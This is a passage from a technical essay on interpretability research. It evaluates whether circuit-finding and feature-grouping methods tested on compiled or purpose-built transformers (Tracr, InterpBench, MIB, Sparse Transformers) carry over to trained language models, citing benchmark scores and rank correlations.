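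Unlike a Tracr model, a Transformer Program has an algorithm that nobody wrote, yet its code is known exactly. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) used this code to explain an error in a program that counts how often each number occurs in a list. The program got every sampled test right but returned six for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs.

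Converting to discrete choices can greatly reduce accuracy. In one addition run, the model with mixed options got 90.5% of its answers completely right partway through training, while the program extracted at that point got 14.2%.

Exact code also doesn't guarantee a readable algorithm. In another task, the program had to list the distinct numbers in order of how often they occur. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, it should have returned 4 3 1 but returned 4 4 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a line that had correctly counted four 4s. The final scoring step used that count to lower the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program output 4 again.

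They could explain this one error, but not how the program ranks numbers in general. The program has over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 attention and MLP components. Each line is precise, but someone would still have to group the lines into steps to understand the program. This is the coarse-graining problem again.

Later work has tried to make this approach more practical. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) changes how training moves from mixed to discrete choices. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it for the ranking task, average accuracy per output token fell from 81.8% to 65.0%, though their version may differ from the original. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from another purpose-built model, the Discrete Transformer.

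## Does success on these models carry over to trained language models?

Researchers test methods on models with known algorithms because they want to use those methods on language models. Whether the results carry over depends on how the two kinds of model differ. Several circuit-finding methods have scores on both, which provides some direct evidence.

### How language models differ

Grouping components is harder in language models because they are much larger, and the number of possible groupings grows very quickly with the number of components. The two components of a typical InterpBench circuit can be grouped in only two ways, but ten components can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Patel and colleagues work with graphs of Gemma-2-2B that contain about 585 features at one pruning setting and 40 to 80 at a stricter one. A method that chooses well between two options could perform very badly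 on graphs of this size.

Each test model also does only one job. In `frac_prevs`, a component either helps to compute the fraction of "x" tokens or does nothing. A language model runs many computations on the same prompt, so a grouping method must also separate the parts used for the behaviour under study from those used for other computations. Some parts may be used for both. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders (SAEs) out of their evaluation partly because a model with one task has too few features to show superposition.

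Most weights in a compiled model are zero, so someone could recover much of its wiring just by listing the nonzero ones. In an ordinary trained model almost every weight is nonzero, so the same list would include almost every possible connection.

The difference that worries me most is that people chose the compiled models' algorithms, writing programs with named steps such as `target_pos`. The sorting model that Huang and colleagues decompiled had instead learned to look repeatedly for the next-smallest number. A compiled model is also certain to have a correct simplified description, because its algorithm existed before its weights did. Nobody knows whether a given behaviour of a language model reduces to a handful of variables. Tests on known programs can therefore show how often a method finds structure that exists, but they are much less informative about how often it reports structure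 where there is none.

### InterpBench's realism tests

Gupta and colleagues used strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) to give InterpBench's models known circuits but realistic weights. They checked in two ways whether the weights were realistic.

They began by plotting the distribution of weights in the first MLP layer's output matrix for `frac_prevs`, using a Tracr model, an SIIT model and a "natural" model, which learned the same task by ordinary training. The SIIT weights were distributed much like the natural ones, while Tracr's were not.

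Comparing weight histograms is a weak test because a histogram shows how many weights have each size but not where they are in the matrix. Randomly shuffling the weights in a trained matrix would destroy its algorithm but leave its histogram unchanged. Models trained without the strict loss also had weights close to the natural ones, even though they failed to implement the intended circuits.

The other test used ACDC, the method that removes edges one at a time. Gupta and colleagues ran it on all three kinds of model at a range of thresholds, replaced the output of each rejected component with its average, and measured the remaining accuracy. They then correlated the accuracy of the SIIT and Tracr models with that of the natural model across thresholds. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the correlation was consistently higher for SIIT than for Tracr. Circuits also seemed harder to find in SIIT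 models than in Tracr models, so results on Tracr alone may be too optimistic.

This is better evidence because it concerns how the models respond to an interpretability method. But a correlation only shows that two curves rise and fall together. If the natural model's accuracy went from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 and the SIIT model's went from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2, the correlation would be 1. For this comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained SIIT models with the same architecture as the Tracr models. The released benchmark models have more and smaller attention heads, so the test doesn't cover them directly.

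The larger gap is that neither test compares SIIT models with a language model. Both compare them with natural models, which are also small networks trained on a single algorithmic task. The tests also don't cover grouping. Two models could respond similarly to ACDC while storing their intermediate variables in quite different ways.

### What a pass or a failure implies

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar rather than a full validation. They are clearly right that passing is not enough, because a method that lists nonzero weights could pass on Tracr models and be useless elsewhere.

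Gupta and colleagues make a stronger claim about failure. They call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't retrieve accurate circuits on these small models won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. They reason that a method that fails on an easy problem will also fail on a hard one. This only works if the small models are easier in every way that matters to the method, and the paper's own results suggest that they aren't.

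In Gupta and colleagues' evaluation, edge attribution patching (EAP) and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC. Both methods rely on gradients, which Gupta and colleagues found were very small in these models. They suggest this may be because training continued until the models scored 100% on both kinds of swap.

It is easy to see how near-perfect training could do this. If a model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, the usual classification loss is $-\ln p$, and its gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is

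$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z}=p-1.$$

At $p=0.9$ the gradient is −0.1. At $p=0.9999$ it is −0.0001, a thousand times smaller.

Shrinking every edge's score by the same factor leaves EAP's ranking unchanged, so small gradients alone don't spoil it. They could do so indirectly, because EAP averages over many inputs and the few with uncertain predictions would dominate. If 99 inputs had a gradient of 0.0001 and one had a gradient of 0.1, the last would supply about 91% of the total. Subnetwork probing balances the model's behaviour against a penalty on circuit size, and a weak gradient could let the penalty outweigh the behaviour. Integrated gradients should suffer less, because they also use points between the clean and corrupted inputs, where the prediction is less certain. This fits the finding that EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did about as well as ACDC.

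Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, for example by repeating the evaluation on checkpoints from earlier in training. If the explanation is right, the failure came from how the test models were made, and it is weak evidence about what would happen in a language model that is less certain of its answers.

Later results also make the failure look less general. On the 16 InterpBench models that Tan and colleagues used, plain EAP did almost as well as EAP-IG. On another model trained in the InterpBench style, included in the *MIB* benchmark, plain EAP scored 0.73 and one version of EAP-IG scored 0.71.

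A failure on a test model is therefore a reason to look for the cause. If the cause also exists in language models, such as two variables that share a direction, the failure is a reason to doubt that the method will work on them. If the cause is a missing gradient or a matrix full of zeros, the failure may not matter for language models.

### Do the same methods win on language models?

*MIB* offers the most direct comparison, because it runs the same methods on its test model and on ordinary language models. The test model has a known circuit for indirect object identification, so *MIB* can score methods there by AUROC. For language models it uses faithfulness, which it defines as

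$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the preference for the correct answer over the one that would be right for the corrupted prompt, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

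The table gives some of the results. GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B do the same task as the test model:

| Method | Test model, AUROC | GPT-2 Small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP with resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
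| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Two methods that score the same on the test model can score very differently on a language model. Information flow routes, which keep an edge if one component's output resembles the next one's input, and EAP-IG over inputs both score 0.71 on the test model. On Qwen, EAP-IG is nearly perfect, while information flow routes are barely better than random.

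Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of removing each edge instead of estimating it, is an imperfect counterexample to the worst-case argument. It did worse than random on the test model but best of all the methods on GPT-2, so a bad score on the known circuit did not predict a bad score on that language model. However, the method is slow, so the benchmark ran it on fewer examples, and it also did badly on Qwen.

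*MIB* has scores for ten methods on all three models. Ranking the methods on each model and correlating the rankings gives:

| Models compared | All ten methods | Without exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|
| Test model and GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Test model and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Leaving out exact edge patching seems fairer because it had less data. The methods' results on the two language models then correlate strongly with each other, but only moderately with those on the test model. With so few methods, several of them variants of EAP, these correlations are very uncertain. Random scores should average 0.5 on the test model but averaged 0.44 over three attempts, so a gap of a few hundredths between methods means little.

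The comparison also changes both the model and the score. On known circuits, Tan and colleagues found that the more faithful method sometimes recovered fewer true edges. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness misranks some circuits in language models too. The rankings might therefore disagree even if the models were alike. Computing CMD on the test model as well would separate the two effects.

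Another drawback of CMD for this purpose is that it gives every circuit size equal weight, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges contribute only about a tenth of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would get a CMD of about 0.015, better than any score for GPT-2 in the table. A method could therefore get a good CMD even if it failed completely at 0.2% of GPT-2's edges, the size of the circuit that Conmy and colleagues found for completing years.

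### Language-model rankings are unstable too

Later entries to the benchmark don't settle how well rankings carry over. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams, but its results table has no score on the known circuit for any of them. The results do show how much a method's score can vary between language models. One method scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its CMD for indirect objects was 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen. Another filters out edges whose effect changes sign when the sample of prompts changes. It was among the best on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B its CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain EAP.

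The ranking can also depend on how a benchmark summarises the same curve. *MIB* has a second score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the average of $f$, so higher is better. If a method's circuits were 1.5 times as strongly biased towards the correct answer as the full model at every size, its CPR would be 1.5, which looks better than a perfect match, but its CMD would be 0.5, which is a bad score.

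The ranking of methods on language models can depend on the metric. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares JuntaLearner with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task from *MIB*. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot the full model. JuntaLearner does much better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92. Changing the ablation method can also reverse a ranking, according to Seth and colleagues' toolkit paper, *CircuitKIT* (2026). A test on known circuits can't be expected to predict the ranking on language models if that ranking changes with the metric and the ablation method.

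*MIB*'s other track is closer to grouping, because it looks for particular variables inside language models. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed variable is the position of the correct answer. Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation, found it with an interchange intervention accuracy of 84% to 100% at the best layer, depending on the model and the question set. For the carry in two-digit addition, accuracy at the best layer was only 65% in Llama and 35% (chance level) in Gemma. *MIB* notes that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. A compiled addition program would rule out the first possibility, so a low score there would be a fault of the method.

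SAE features did no better than ordinary activation dimensions in this track, and often did worse. This matters because many supernode methods start from learned features. A later entry improved the scores with nonlinear projections, but flexible maps can also confirm parasite features, so the higher scores might not mean that it found more of the variables the models use.

### Automatic supernodes on arithmetic

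Patel and colleagues give the clearest example of a grouping method that succeeds on one behaviour of a language model and fails on another. Their method starts from an attribution graph, which describes how a model produced its answer to a single prompt. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, and an edge shows how much one feature contributed to another. Grouping the features into supernodes by hand can take one to two hours.

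To automate this, Patel and colleagues gave a language model five texts that activate each feature, along with the tokens the feature makes more or less likely, and asked for a short description. The language model then grouped the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, added the rest in batches, and finally merged and cleaned up the groups. They didn't give it the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position, so it grouped features by what they seemed to be about, without information about which ones worked together.

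This is good enough when the intermediate step is a familiar concept such as Texas, because features for Texas respond to text about Texas. The method failed on only 3 of the 100 questions about capitals. In two of these, the graph contained the relevant features but the method missed them, and in the third, the graph contained none.

The steps in addition don't usually have names in ordinary text. Suppose a feature helps with 26 + 38 by responding to a 6 and an 8 in the final digits. The texts that activate it most might be dates, prices or page numbers, and a language model would reasonably describe it as "numbers in dates". This helps explain why only 12 of the 1,885 addition groups had names that referred to an arithmetic step. Most were named after surface tokens, and another 29% after the numbers their features promote. The names included "year digits" and "digits and currency" for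 60 + 90, and "plus sign" and "digit tokens" for 114 + 405.

The count is based on the groups' names, not the features inside them, so it could be too pessimistic. A group called "digit tokens" might contain exactly the features that compute the last digit. Patel and colleagues could have checked this by changing a group's activations and seeing whether only the last digit changed. They ran such interventions on the questions about capitals but didn't report any for addition.

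The coherence test on which these groups scored 87% is nearly circular, because the judge model picks out a group's member by reading feature descriptions, and a language model formed the groups by reading the same kind of descriptions. This may also explain why, on 15 graphs that people had annotated, the automatic groups scored 93% and the human ones only 67%, though the human groups were much smaller. When the judge instead had to recognise texts that activate the features, the automatic groups scored 83% and the human ones 82%. On addition, the score on this second test was 70%, against 50% by chance.

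A researcher who used coherence to choose a grouping method would have found nothing wrong with the addition groups. Patel and colleagues noticed the problem because earlier work had described how language models add, and that description, though uncertain, was more useful here than a coherence score.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is, rather than by a written description. To compare two features, they look up the model's internal activations at those tokens and calculate the smallest total distance the weight must move to turn one set into the other. For example, if feature 1 has half its weight at 0 and half at 1, and feature 2 has half at 1 and half at 2, the distance is 1. They group features with small distances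 between them into the same supernode. They report that the distance can distinguish several features for adding digits that other methods confuse.

They also prove that their method recovers the true match for a feature if the best candidate is closer than the next one by more than twice the estimation error. The "true" match here is the candidate that would be closest, by the same distance measure, with unlimited data. The theorem therefore only addresses errors from sampling noise, and doesn't show that the groups correspond to steps of an algorithm.

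For example, in the compiled model `frac_prevs`, `is_x` and the input dimension for "x" are active on exactly the same tokens, so the method would merge them, and Huang and Hahn's method probably would too. A trained language model could easily have pairs like this, and nobody would have the labels needed to notice them.

### Models in between

Some newer models have more in common with language models but keep part of the known answer. They differ in which part:

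| Model | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | Which heads and MLP layers carry out each step | The directions that hold each variable |
| Tracr-Injection | A subspace trained to hold a program's variables | How the rest of the pretrained model works |
| Sparse Transformer | Every MLP neuron and the vector it writes | Which neurons form a step, and the algorithm |

Tracr-Injection distils a compiled program into GPT-2 Large, so a grouping method would have to find the program's variables among everything else the model has learned. This is a much more realistic test for missed variables than a compiled model provides. It can't give a full count of false variables, because an extra variable reported outside the injected subspace might be an error or something GPT-2 really uses.

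The injected variables are probably also easier to find than learned ones. Training requires a linear projection of the model's activations to match the compiled program, so methods that look for linear directions have an advantage. The algorithms that Sah wrote directly into Granite and Qwen, in separate dimensions, have more certain labels but are probably even easier to find.

Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach with their Sparse Transformer, the small story model described earlier. They let so few of its neurons be active at a time that each should take on a single meaning, but they didn't choose its algorithm.

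This mostly worked. A language model described each of 100 neurons and then used the description to predict which texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For neurons in ordinary transformers, they were right 61% of the time when the transformer predicted text equally well and 67% when its layers were equally wide.

The circuits are small enough to read. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only eleven MLP neurons and setting the rest to zero preserves 95% of that probability. Some of the eleven respond to words such as "for" and "something", some to a hungry character, and some promote verbs or "eat" itself. Strongly reversing the hunger neuron made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 further prompts, 50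 or fewer neurons were enough, with a median of 12.

These circuits would be good for testing grouping methods, but their correct groups aren't known. Korznikov and colleagues sorted the eleven neurons into three groups by looking at what each one responds to, which is how people group features in ordinary models. Setting those eleven neurons to zero still leaves about a fifth of the answer's original probability, so the circuit isn't the only route to the answer. The known neurons are also all in MLP layers. There is no comparable list of known parts for the attention heads, which move information about Jack's hunger to the end of the sentence.

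The model is also small, with only five layers. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions to measure how much sparsity worsens text prediction. According to the formula they fitted, a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons per layer to predict text equally well. If that held for larger models, researchers could build sparse ones that do multi-step reasoning or arithmetic, where the groups are harder to guess from the meaning of each neuron. So far, the formula is based on small models trained only on children's stories.
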